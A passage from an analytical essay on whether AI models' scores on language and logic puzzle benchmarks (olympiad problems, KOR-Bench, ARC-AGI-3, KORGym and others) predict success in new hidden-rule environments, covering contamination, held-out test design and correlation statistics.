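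Differences between the respelled versions support the same conclusion. GPT-5's score drops from 0.48 to 0.29 if each question counts only for the version on which the model did worst. All the versions hide the language about equally well, so lost knowledge can't explain why a model solves one and fails another. Some of the drop is due to chance, since a model with an independent 80% chance of answering each version correctly would get all six right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The rest may come from how particular spellings break into tokens.

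The same kind of check works for puzzles in other formats. *A2RBench* (2026) uses automatically generated abstract puzzles and compares accuracy before and after a change of symbols, such as replacing 0 with *a*.

### New puzzles in 2026

Newer models do much better on olympiad puzzles, including ones they cannot have seen. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which the organisers had kept secret. Members of the olympiad's jury marked five systems' answers and explanations by the criteria they used for the contestants. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70.0 needed for a gold medal, and would have come fourth among the human contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

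These results rule out memorised answers but not knowledge of the languages, because the problems kept their original spelling. Sánchez and colleagues looked for such knowledge in two ways. They first gave nine models multiple-choice questions about the five languages and their words. The models knew a fair amount, but those that knew more were not reliably better at the puzzles (a correlation of 0.38). For example, Kimi K2.6 answered 83.2% of the knowledge questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 only 68.7%, but Claude's automatic score on the puzzles was 75.1 and Kimi's was 45.2.

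Sánchez and colleagues also removed the languages' names and background information from the problems. The average score fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant for any of the seven models tested. They conclude that prior knowledge does not significantly help. This fairly summarizes the tests, but five problems are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15.2 to a gain of 10.0.

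The effect was clear for one language, Yélî Dnye, where scores fell by 5.8 points. The name was a clue because *Dnye* means "language", and one question required the solver to translate the phrase for "English language".

Older, published puzzles deserve more suspicion because models may have memorised their answers. When Majmudar and Filatova deleted single examples from British olympiad puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well as before on 21 of the 53, even though it had judged the altered puzzles unsolvable when shown the answers. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. An unchanged score doesn't necessarily indicate memorisation, since a deletion often affects only a few of a puzzle's questions. Deleting examples from respelled puzzles would help to separate memorisation from inference, because respelling makes memorised answers harder to recall but preserves the relations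 between words.

A model can still use its general knowledge of how languages work when a problem is respelled or new. A model trained on hundreds of grammars can look for common features such as plural endings, vowel harmony and elaborate kinship terms. Sánchez and colleagues found that open models discussed Tupian kinship systems while working on a problem about Sakurabiat, a Tupian language, but could not show that this helped. If it does, a high score partly reflects knowledge of which linguistic rules are likely, which would be of little use in a game with moving blocks and coloured switches.

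So the first premise holds fairly well for respelled or unpublished puzzles, if "knowledge" means knowing the particular language or the answers. It is much weaker for published puzzles in their original form.

### New rules and changed rules

Another way to make prior knowledge less useful is to invent a rule and explain it to the model. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) has 25 rules in each of five categories, with ten questions per rule. The categories are arithmetic with new symbols, logic, ciphers, puzzles, and stories whose facts differ from the real world's. Many of the rules adapt existing ones. For example, the team made the ciphers by altering the substitution tables and steps of uncommon encryption methods found on websites.

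The stories show most directly when a model falls back on what it already knows. One question, set in the world of the anime *Attack on Titan*, asks for the most reliable way to preserve food. Refrigeration is among the options, but the right answer in that world is a very cold mineral called Iceburst Stone. When given the story's facts, GPT-4o answered 92.0% of such questions correctly and gave the real-world answer to 4.8%. Without them, it answered 9.2% correctly and gave the real-world answer to 81.6%.

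KOR-Bench gives weaker evidence that its overall score measures reasoning. Ma and colleagues compared 21 models' scores on KOR-Bench and six established tests, and found the closest correlation with MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects. They cite this as support because MMLU-Pro requires a lot of reasoning. But earlier they list MMLU-Pro among the tests that depend on knowledge and make it hard to distinguish reasoning from recall.

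Researchers can also change familiar rules instead of inventing new ones. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) does this with "counterfactual tasks". In base 9, for example, 15 + 14 = 30, because 5 + 4 makes nine, which carries as 1. A model trained mostly on ordinary arithmetic may answer 29. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the results for 11 such tasks. GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 could all do some of the altered versions, but they consistently did worse than on the normal ones.

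On most tasks, the models that did best under the normal rules also did best under the changed ones. A score that depends a good deal on familiarity can therefore rank models correctly while overstating how well they will do when the rules change. There were exceptions, such as a spatial task on which GPT-4 was the most accurate model under normal conditions but had the largest drop in accuracy under the changed ones. All of these models are several generations old, so the size of the drops is only of historical interest.

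### Applying a rule and finding one

In both kinds of test, the model knows the rule it has to follow. In a language puzzle, it must first find the rule from examples, which is called induction. For instance, it might have to work out from five translated sentences that *-ti* marks plural nouns. A model could be good at applying a known rule and poor at induction, or the reverse.

Ma and colleagues tested both with the same questions. In one condition the model saw the rule. In another it saw three solved examples and no rule, and in a third it saw only the question. GPT-4o's accuracy was as follows:

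| Category | Rule stated | Three solved examples | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic symbols | 86.0% | 24.8% | 12.8% |
| Logic | 52.4% | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Ciphers | 42.8% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Puzzles | 16.8% | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Stories | 92.0% | 60.4% | 9.2% |
| All | 58.0% | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Replacing the rule with examples roughly halved the score, which may be due to poor induction or to examples that don't determine the answer. Olympiad authors make sure that their examples do, but three examples of a cipher may not be enough to reconstruct a table of 26 letters. GPT-4o's near-total failure on ciphers may therefore be due more to the examples than to the model's reasoning.

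The ranking of the models also changed, which is harder to explain by missing evidence because every model had to work without a stated rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of 16 models when given the rules (59.0%) but ninth when given only examples (18.6%). Choosing the model with the best score on stated rules would therefore have meant passing over eight models that were better at discovering them. This was a single comparison of 2024 models, and it did not include o1-preview, the best model on KOR-Bench at the time (72.9% with stated rules).

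Models still make errors when they are given help with induction. For two problems with short solutions, Khouja and colleagues gave four models written guidance on the steps. The average score on the respelled versions rose from 0.66 to 0.76, so about a quarter of the answers were still wrong. Some of these errors must have come from applying the rules or from misunderstanding the guidance.

Garnham and Shareghi (2026), in *Could language models win the International Linguistics Olympiad?*, separated the two steps without giving the model any extra information. They told it to write out the rules of the language before answering any questions, and combined the answers of up to 32 copies. On a smaller version of LINGOLY-TOO, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 23.4% to 36.5%. A single prompt and reply can therefore understate what a model can do, although part of the gain came from combining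 many answers. Their conclusion that even the most capable models had not solved such puzzles is out of date, given the medal-level scores on the 2026 olympiad.

Those medals required some induction, since the jury also gave marks for stating the rules. Even so, the jurors noticed that human contestants tended to build one compact account of all the data, whereas models more often worked from one question to the next. On the Yélî Dnye problem, for example, Gemini 3.6 Flash explained its early answers with the wrong theory that object names came from colour words. When a later question asked how the colour words were formed, it correctly explained that some repeat part of a word and others compare the colour to something.

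Sánchez and colleagues asked for a separate explanation each time, which encouraged this. Even so, a model can earn a good score on a static test without settling on one consistent set of rules. That could be a bigger problem in a hidden-rule environment, because an agent that holds a wrong theory will also use it to decide what to try next.

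## What must be held out for a rule to be new

Researchers test the second premise, that a score generalises to unseen puzzles, by holding some puzzles out of the model's training. A held-out puzzle may differ from the training puzzles in a single word or in its whole rule, and success supports very different claims in the two cases.

### From a new puzzle to a new domain

Imagine a machine that takes a row of letters and returns another row. A model has practised two rules for this machine. One reverses the row, so that ABC becomes CBA. The other doubles the first letter, so that ABC becomes AABC. Researchers can now test the model on something new in five ways, which form a ladder from the smallest change to the largest:

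| What is new | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | DKPW → WPKD | The model can apply a practised rule to new rows |
| Surface form | red, green, blue → blue, green, red | The model's grasp of the rule does not depend on letters |
| Combination | ABC → CCBA | The model can join rules it has practised |
| Basic rule | ABCDE → ACE | The model can find an unpractised rule in a familiar format |
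| Domain | A simulated greenhouse, where the solver varies light and water to learn what makes a plant flower | The model can find rules when the objects, actions and evidence are new too |

The combination reverses ABC and then doubles the first letter to give CCBA. The opposite order would give CBAA, so the model has to find the order as well as the rules. *ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) calls this ability compositional generalization and tests it with four number puzzles, including Sudoku.

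The new basic rule deletes every second letter. Reversing a row keeps its length, and doubling adds a letter, so no sequence of the practised rules can shorten a row. The model therefore can't solve this puzzle by recombining what it practised.

Success with new combinations of known rules is weak evidence that a solver can learn new basic rules, because it can succeed by a method that can't find them. Suppose a program has 20 built-in rules and tries every sequence of up to three. That makes 20 + 20² + 20³ = 8,420 candidates, which a computer can compare with the examples almost instantly. The program would find every such combination, but never a rule that its built-in rules can't express. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, used a similar method, solving about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search over a library of hand-written operations.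 The winning program had never seen those tasks, but its author had already supplied the operations needed to solve them.

The ladder ranks tests by how much the designer changes, but even a small change can greatly affect a model's performance. Battleday and colleagues converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games from coloured grids into short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of these versions, although it had scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in their original format. The semi-private games are harder, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

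Whether a rule is new also depends on what the model has already encountered. Deleting every second letter is new to a model trained only on reversal and doubling, but a large language model has probably seen it many times in pretraining, the first stage of its training.

### Familiar puzzles with unusual rules

*HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) alters ten familiar puzzle games to make 5,250 variants. Some variants change the surface, such as by replacing Sudoku's digits with letters. Others change the rules, such as by requiring all the digits on each diagonal to be different. Some are larger or more complicated, and others are unsolvable. All 21 models tested did worse on the variants than on 1,389 ordinary puzzles. Scores generally fell less for better reasoners, but some large models with middling scores on the ordinary puzzles did badly on the variants.

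Liang and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on memorised patterns. But they also found that added complexity was the main source of difficulty, and a model that has memorised nothing can still fail a puzzle because it is more complicated. *Sudoku-Bench* (2025) has the same problem. The best models at the time solved fewer than 15% of its Sudoku variants, but those variants often give no starting digits, while a standard 9×9 grid needs at least 17.

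One Minesweeper variant comes closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliarity. Each number normally counts the mines next to a square, but in the variant it counts the adjacent *clusters* of mines. The variant's puzzles also contain more clues, which leaves fewer possibilities to search, yet the models were less accurate on them. The cause is still uncertain, because the player must also work out which mines belong to the same cluster.

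HardcoreLogic states its altered rules in the prompt, so it tests whether models can apply an unusual rule, not whether they can find one.

### New combinations and new basic rules

Witness, the path-drawing environment, most clearly separates new combinations of basic rules from new basic rules. Ning and colleagues built 22 games for training. Four validation games combine basic rules from the training games in new ways, and four others use basic rules that the training games lack. Another 17 games are private and also have rules absent from training.

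The two validation groups also differ in where their rules come from. The new combinations use rules from *The Witness*, a video game released in 2016, while a computer pipeline generated the new basic rules. Models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the video game's rules, and Ning and colleagues state that "held-out" refers only to their own later training. If a model does better on the new combinations, its pretraining may be part of the reason. Ning and colleagues also used the validation games to choose which version of their trained model to keep, which tends to inflate its scores on those games, so the private games are a better test.

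The pipeline uses one description of each generated rule to write two separate programs that check whether a path is valid. It compares their results on every possible path across a set of test boards, and discards the rule if the results still differ after four rounds of corrections. It then removes the rule to confirm that more paths become valid, and compares the rule with those already in its archive. Finally, a language model plays the finished game without seeing the rule, to test whether a player can discover it.

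These checks catch ambiguous, redundant and duplicate rules, but they can't show that a rule is absent from pretraining. The pipeline rejected 5 of 42 candidates, most often because models couldn't learn them, so the checks may also remove some of the most unfamiliar rules. Every rule concerns which paths across a grid are valid, so even the private games stay within one domain.

Most benchmarks don't allow this kind of comparison. Ning and colleagues list what separates training from testing in eight of them:

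| Benchmark | What the test holds out from training |
|---|---|
| Witness | Combinations and basic rules |
| lmgame-Bench (published video games such as Tetris) | Whole games |
| Enigmata (generated logic puzzles) | Instances |
| ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench, HardcoreLogic, MazeBench, gg-bench | No training experiment on the models tested |

Researchers can't confidently place a model's success on the ladder without knowing its training set, because a game that looks entirely new to its designer may be a new instance of something the model was trained on.

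### Public and private games

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the fully private set for its competition. Both private sets are deliberately harder than the public one and share few mechanics with it.

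Public scores may therefore be a poor guide to private ones. One winner of the first 2026 milestone prizes found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, according to ARC Prize's announcement. On the earlier grid puzzles, many language models did much worse outside the public set, according to an analysis by Poetiq, a company that builds ARC solvers, cited in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. The Decoder interprets the drop as a sign of memorisation, but a harder private set would produce the same drop.

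Battleday and colleagues' design makes such a gap easier to interpret. They released three DiG-bench games from each of seven difficulty tiers and kept the other 49 private. Gemini 3.1 Pro won similar shares of the public and private games, and people were about equally efficient at both, so the two groups are about equally hard. The model predates the games' release, so its results can't show whether published solutions would have helped it. If a later model does much better on the public games, leakage will be the likely explanation.

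A private game also needs to differ from the other games in its own set. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation's designers asked whether one program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. In the letter machine, for example, one program can reverse both letters and colours.

This threshold is lenient. If the separate solutions take 100 lines each, the test flags the two games only when a joint program takes 100 lines or fewer. Two games that share half their rules might need a joint program of 150 lines. That is only 25% shorter than the two solutions combined, so the games would pass.

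### How a hidden test stops being new

A test can stop being new even if nobody leaks it. Battleday and colleagues suspect that models can win many of their unpublished games because developers now train them on a vast range of simulated environments. A short new game may then resemble a mix of games the model has practised. The unpublished 2025 olympiad problems had a similar weakness, because the languages they used were public even though the answers were secret.

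A model can also become familiar with a test's format. ARC's grid puzzles reach language models as arrays of numbers, each of which stands for a colour. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the colours. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC's colour code does. The Foundation takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. The match doesn't show that the model had seen private puzzles, because the public ones use the same code.

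Developers who know the format of a hidden test can train for it without seeing any of its tasks. In the method the *ARC-AGI-3* report describes, a model writes new tasks in the style of the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such tasks, little in the hidden set may be unfamiliar to the model. A developer who generated thousands of rules for the letter machine would almost certainly include "delete every second letter", so a test meant to present a new basic rule would only present new instances of a familiar one.

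The Foundation believes that this happened to the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether by accident or by design. Its only evidence is the colour code, which shows familiarity with the format more directly than it shows training on look-alike tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) likewise attributes "new forms of benchmark contamination" to the way models' reasoning depends on their knowledge of a domain.

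Competition entrants openly prepare for the test. The team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition generated synthetic training puzzles and scored 24% on the private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score a year later was 91.25%. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard. A model this small is unlikely to reason well in general, so preparing for the format can probably produce a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2.

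Developers can also build preparation into the harness. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), Frieder presents a system that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. Its agents test ideas about a game with short runs of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so the score is good evidence that the system can handle unseen games of this type. It is much weaker evidence about the greenhouse, where a different way of gathering evidence might work better.

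Even among ARC-AGI-3 games, a harness may transfer unevenly. The Foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. Neither game was among the three, so the harness helped with at least one game it wasn't built for. The Foundation nevertheless concludes that success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

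The Foundation's official leaderboard excludes systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3, but the Foundation can't inspect everything a commercial model trained on, so GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to place on the ladder. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% on the semi-private games in a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. The model can clearly master ARC-AGI-3 games it hasn't seen, but ARC Prize cautions that these games have closed-ended goals and deterministic mechanics, unlike much of the real world. The same model solved only 23% of the levels in Witness's private games, although the harness was different and one failed level ended the run.

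### Designing a test of new domains

Secrecy keeps a test new but makes it harder to check. Outsiders can't look for ambiguous rules or programming errors, and they can't repeat the experiment without the organiser's help. A program that generates games avoids some of these problems, because researchers can publish its method and regularly replace the games. But the replacements may all belong to one narrow family, as Witness's path rules do, and developers can use a similar generator to produce unlimited practice material.

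A test with many games can also look broader than it is. Suppose a model's true success rate varies across domains with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If researchers sample four domains at random, its average has a standard error of at least 20/√4 = 10 points, however many levels each domain contains. With 16 domains, the minimum falls to 5 points.

To support a claim about new domains, researchers would need to:

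- hold out several whole domains that differ in their objects, actions and kinds of evidence, preferably written by separate teams;
- use a model with inspectable training data, or at least one that its developer finished before anyone published the domains or anything modelled on them;
- fix the model, prompts and harness before the first run, and rule out practice on look-alike tasks;
- remove any task that random play, or a search through known rules, can solve;
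- include familiar tasks that people find equally hard, so that extra difficulty can't explain a lower score in the new domains;
- let independent auditors inspect the private tasks, and publish a sample of equal difficulty;
- record each model's puzzle score, and the forecast based on it, before running the model in the new domains.

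## Correlations across people and across models

Researchers can directly test whether puzzle scores predict performance in new environments by giving the same solvers both kinds of task and correlating the scores. Psychologists have done this with people since the 1970s. In early studies, intelligence test scores seemed almost unrelated to how well people handled an unfamiliar system. Later studies found a clear relationship, partly because they measured performance better.

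### People in simulated worlds

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues asked 48 people to each spend ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with about 2,000 linked variables. The researchers told them to look after the town's welfare but left them to find out how its economy worked. Lohhausen was therefore a hidden-rule environment with a vague goal. Participants' intelligence scores had little relation to how well they ran the town.

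This result is surprising if one thinks of intelligence as most laypeople do. *Problem-Solving and Intelligence* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann, 2020) describes the ability to solve complex problems as a defining feature of that view. Perhaps the tests measured the wrong ability. The Lohhausen score may also have been unreliable, meaning that the same person might have scored very differently on a second attempt. Each participant ran one town once, and an early mistake could affect everything that followed.

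Unreliable measurement weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the simulation).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.60, the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.90 and a single simulated town has a reliability of 0.30. The observed correlation will be about 0.31. If each person works through eight equally reliable simulations, the reliability of their average score rises to (8 × 0.30) ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.30), or about 0.77. Without any change in people's ability, the observed correlation rises to 0.50.

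MicroDYN, a later test, takes this approach, replacing the one large town with a series of small, unrelated systems. In one, the solver coaches a handball team and can vary three kinds of training, labelled only A, B and C. The solver changes the amounts, watches what happens to the players' motivation, throwing power and exhaustion, and draws arrows to show what affects what. The solver then has a few steps to bring the three outcomes to given targets.

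*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and performance in such simulations. Intelligence therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in performance, and the rest had other sources, including measurement error. The correlation was strongest for the newest kind of test, in which people work on several small systems. The choice of intelligence test made no significant difference.

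Better reliability is one likely reason for the stronger correlation. But the small systems are also more like puzzles than Lohhausen was. A solver can understand the handball team by varying one kind of training at a time, and the instructions state the targets. Comparing old and new simulations can't separate these two explanations, because the simulations differ in both ways.

*Complex Problem Solving – More than Reasoning?* (Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke, 2012) addresses the closest human counterpart to the question about AI models. In the study, 222 university students took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a knowledge-independent test in which the solver picks the shape that completes a visual pattern, and MicroDYN, a set of environments with hidden rules. Students who did better on the matrices were better at discovering the rules. Their reasoning helped them control the environments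 only indirectly, through their knowledge of those rules.

That fits the third premise of the argument from puzzles, that new environments require the same reasoning. In the same study, MicroDYN scores also helped predict students' school grades even after accounting for their matrix scores, which suggests that interactive tasks measure something that static puzzles don't.

A later study by Kretzschmar, Neubert and colleagues (2016), included in the thesis *Complex Problem Solving and Organizational Psychology*, qualifies this. It used both a broad set of intelligence tests and a narrow measure of reasoning with figures. Adding interactive tasks improved predictions of grades based on the narrow measure, but not those based on the broad set. Other non-interactive tests may therefore capture part of what one kind of puzzle misses.

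### Why models may differ from people

Someone who is good at puzzles usually also has a reasonable memory and can follow through on a plan. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) says that we associate reasoning in people with capabilities such as broad knowledge and strong memory. These abilities may not occur together as they do in people when the test-taker is a language model. A model's memory in a long game depends partly on whether its harness stores notes, and a developer can train a model on millions of puzzles without teaching it to explore.

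Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives three further reasons for caution about applying the statistics of human testing to models. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, so the available models are not a representative sample. The population of models also changes much faster than the human population. Finally, a model's size is a known design parameter that strongly affects its scores on most tasks, and people have no equivalent.

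We therefore can't estimate the correlation among models from the correlation of 0.43 among people. The correlation among models could be much higher, because better-funded models tend to be better at everything, or much lower if the models differ mainly in what their developers trained them to do.

### A high correlation that disappears at the top

*KORGym* (2025) illustrates several of the problems. It contains 51 games inspired by KOR-Bench, the test with invented rules. Nineteen language models played games in five categories, including puzzles (such as reconstructing a word from a grid of letters) and control games (such as Minesweeper, Snake and Tetris). In multi-turn games, each model played from 20 starting positions, with up to 100 turns from each.

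The column headings in KORGym's summary table appear to be mixed up. Recalculating the averages from the individual games shows that the column headed "control interaction" contains the puzzle scores and the column headed "mathematical and logical" contains the control scores. With the columns relabelled, puzzle and control scores correlate at 0.87 across the 19 models.

Someone choosing between leading models needs to know whether the correlation holds among those models. These are the seven with the best overall scores:

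| Model | Puzzle score | Control score | Puzzle rank | Control rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 63 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 (thinking) | 93 | 50 | 2 | 7 |
| o1 | 83 | 74 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82 | 66 | 4 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 81 | 77 | 5 | 1 |
| Doubao 1.5 (thinking) | 74 | 65 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 55 | 58 | 7 | 6 |

The ordinary correlation for these seven is −0.01. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. With *n* models and no ties, it equals

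1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*).

The differences in rank are 4, 5, 1, 1, 4, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 64. The rank correlation is therefore 1 − 384/336, or −0.14. Across all 19 models it is 0.89. Puzzle scores identify the weak models very well but don't help in choosing among the strong ones. (With the headings as printed, the ordinary correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.25, so the conclusion is similar.)

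Some of this drop is a statistical effect called restriction of range. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less among professional players, who are nearly all tall. If *u* is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread in the full group, a correlation *r* should shrink to about

*ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

provided that the relationship is a straight line with even scatter and that selection is by the first score. The top seven models have 41% of the full group's spread in puzzle scores, so a correlation of 0.87 should fall to about 0.59.

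The observed value is much lower, but seven models are too few to rule out restriction of range as the full explanation. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.01 in a sample of seven runs from −0.76 to 0.75, which includes 0.59. The interval also assumes that the models are independent, which they are not. Seven of the 19 models are Qwen models or smaller models built on Qwen, and several others are pairs from one company, one with extended reasoning and one without.

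All of the top seven models write out long reasoning before answering, and most of the other 12 do not. The high overall correlation thus partly reflects one change in how companies built models, which improved scores in both categories at once. The scores of all 19 models may provide little more information than a single comparison between models that write out long reasoning and models that don't.

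Even a strong correlation in KORGym would be indirect evidence about discovering hidden rules, because its prompts explain how to play. The categories also overlap in format, since the puzzle category includes Wordle, where a player guesses a word over several turns and learns from each reply. Many games in the puzzle category also require a good English vocabulary.

### Removing general capability

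Suppose puzzle scores and success in a new environment correlate at 0.80 across a large set of models. This could be because both require the same kind of inference, or because newer and larger models are better at both, as they are at translation and medical exams. A partial correlation helps separate these explanations by estimating how closely the two scores are related among models with equal general capability.

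Let *p* be the puzzle score, *e* the environment score and *g* a measure of general capability. The partial correlation is

(*r*ₚₑ − *r*ₚ𝓰 × *r*ₑ𝓰) ÷ √((1 − *r*ₚ𝓰²)(1 − *r*ₑ𝓰²)).

If general capability correlates at 0.90 with puzzle scores and 0.85 with environment scores, it alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 between them. Subtracting this from the original correlation of 0.80 leaves 0.035. Dividing this remainder by √(0.19 × 0.2775), or about 0.23, gives a partial correlation of 0.15.

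The result is sensitive to small errors. If the original correlation were 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.37, and if it were 0.75, it would be −0.07. A study would need precise estimates of all three correlations to tell whether puzzles add anything.

Scores on KORGym's mathematical and logical games can serve as a crude measure of general capability. They correlate at 0.90 with the puzzle scores and 0.93 with the control scores. Adjusting for them reduces the correlation between puzzle and control scores from 0.87 to 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.6. This adjustment may remove too much of the correlation, because the mathematical games include Sudoku and other tasks that require the reasoning puzzles are supposed to measure.

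Puzzle scores can rank models correctly even when the partial correlation is low, although a broad exam might do just as well. The claim that puzzles measure a particular ability needed in new environments requires evidence that puzzle scores predict success there better than a general measure does.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines general capability in a much larger sample of 4,395 openly available models. Kearns compared their scores on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were once difficult for language models. The average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the effect of each model's size. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tests, but models of the same size also differ in ways that affect many tasks at once.

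Agreement between tasks varied widely. Two tasks that involve keeping track of objects' attributes had a rank correlation of 0.93. The lowest correlation, 0.11, was between judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and working out who is telling the truth in a chain of statements. One general ability alone would not easily explain such large differences.

Earlier studies had summarised benchmark scores with a small number of underlying factors. When Kearns did this in the standard way, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation. Kearns suspected that this factor was mostly a stand-in for model size, and proposed a "structured capabilities model" in which size influences several abilities, which influence scores. In the new model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

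The dominant factor seems to have broken up because Kearns's new model also transforms the scores, to allow for guessing and for the levelling-off near 0% and 100%. A version with that transformation but without size produced almost the same division, with factors of 41% and 37%. Adding size made little difference, so the division may not be evidence that adjusting for size reveals separate abilities.

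Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, estimating each model's abilities from the other 18, and using the weakest 80% of models on the missing task to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error on the transformed scale was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for an older method that summarises scores without allowing for measurement error, and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of that difference came from one task.

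The structured model's predictions were worst for two small knowledge-independent puzzles, one about a chain of truthful and untruthful statements and one about finding a gap in someone's schedule. Scores on these puzzles were hard to predict from other static tests, even though none of the tasks required exploring or acting. Interactive environments do require this, so they differ from the puzzles more than the other static tests do.

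### Predicting agents from static tests

The most encouraging result for prediction comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Ruan and colleagues wanted to forecast the abilities of large models without the expense of training a series of smaller ones. Traditional scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computing power used in training, but developers differ in how efficiently they use that power. The team therefore compared models by their scores on ordinary benchmarks.

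The study used the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. One weighted average of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages accounted for about 97%. Within a family, the first average rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. To predict a model's score on a new task, the method combines the three averages and passes the result through an S-shaped curve, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%.

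Ruan and colleagues then applied the method to chat models on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many turns. They fitted the curve to the weaker 90% of models and predicted the scores of the rest, which is harder than predicting their ranking. The predictions were accurate even though the held-out models scored more than ten percentage points higher than those used for fitting.

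The test was small, however, with only three predictions for held-out models: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Programming scores had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks, and none of the static tests was a language or grid puzzle. (One of them, ARC-C, has a similar name to ARC-AGI but consists of school science questions.) The study therefore supports the idea that a *mixture* of static tests can predict how well agents do on familiar kinds of work. Its models are now several generations old, and few had much training in acting as agents. Developers have since trained models heavily for agentic work, which could have changed the relationship between static and agentic scores.

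*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compares eight models' scores on 20 static benchmarks with their scores on individual well-known games, such as Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. Sokoban scores had strong rank correlations with scores on mathematics and programming tests. Scores on Tetris and on 2048, a game of merging numbered tiles, were closely related to scores on two puzzle tests, EnigmaEval and the *New York Times* word game Connections. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025), published two months later, makes a similar comparison and also links Sokoban to mathematics and programming tests.

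With only eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing one game with 20 unrelated benchmarks gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one correlation, positive or negative, will be that strong by luck. Real benchmarks overlap, which changes the exact figure, but the strongest of many correlations may still be due to chance.

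The benchmark also includes a formula that predicts how models rank in each game from their scores in language, physics, vision, mathematics and programming. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.93 for Sokoban, 0.83 for Tetris and only 0.25 for 2048. The formula has five weights and a constant, so it can fit eight models closely by chance. With unrestricted weights, five meaningless predictors would explain 5/7 of the variation on average, for a correlation of about 0.85. The formula's weights are all zero or positive, which makes such a close fit less likely, but only a test on new models could show that the formula works.

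The results for 2048 also show that a correlation can be misleading when scores on the outcome measure vary little. On the benchmark's scale, random play scores about 100, and the models scored between 105 and 129 even with a harness, so small chance differences could easily change their order. Without the harness, 40% of runs across the games did no better than random play, compared with about 13% with it. As with Lohhausen, a weak correlation may be due to how researchers measured performance in the environment.

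The games' rules are also well known, so a model can know how to play before its first move. The study therefore measures skill at playing a known game, which is only part of what a hidden-rule environment requires.

### When the task is the same but the evidence is not

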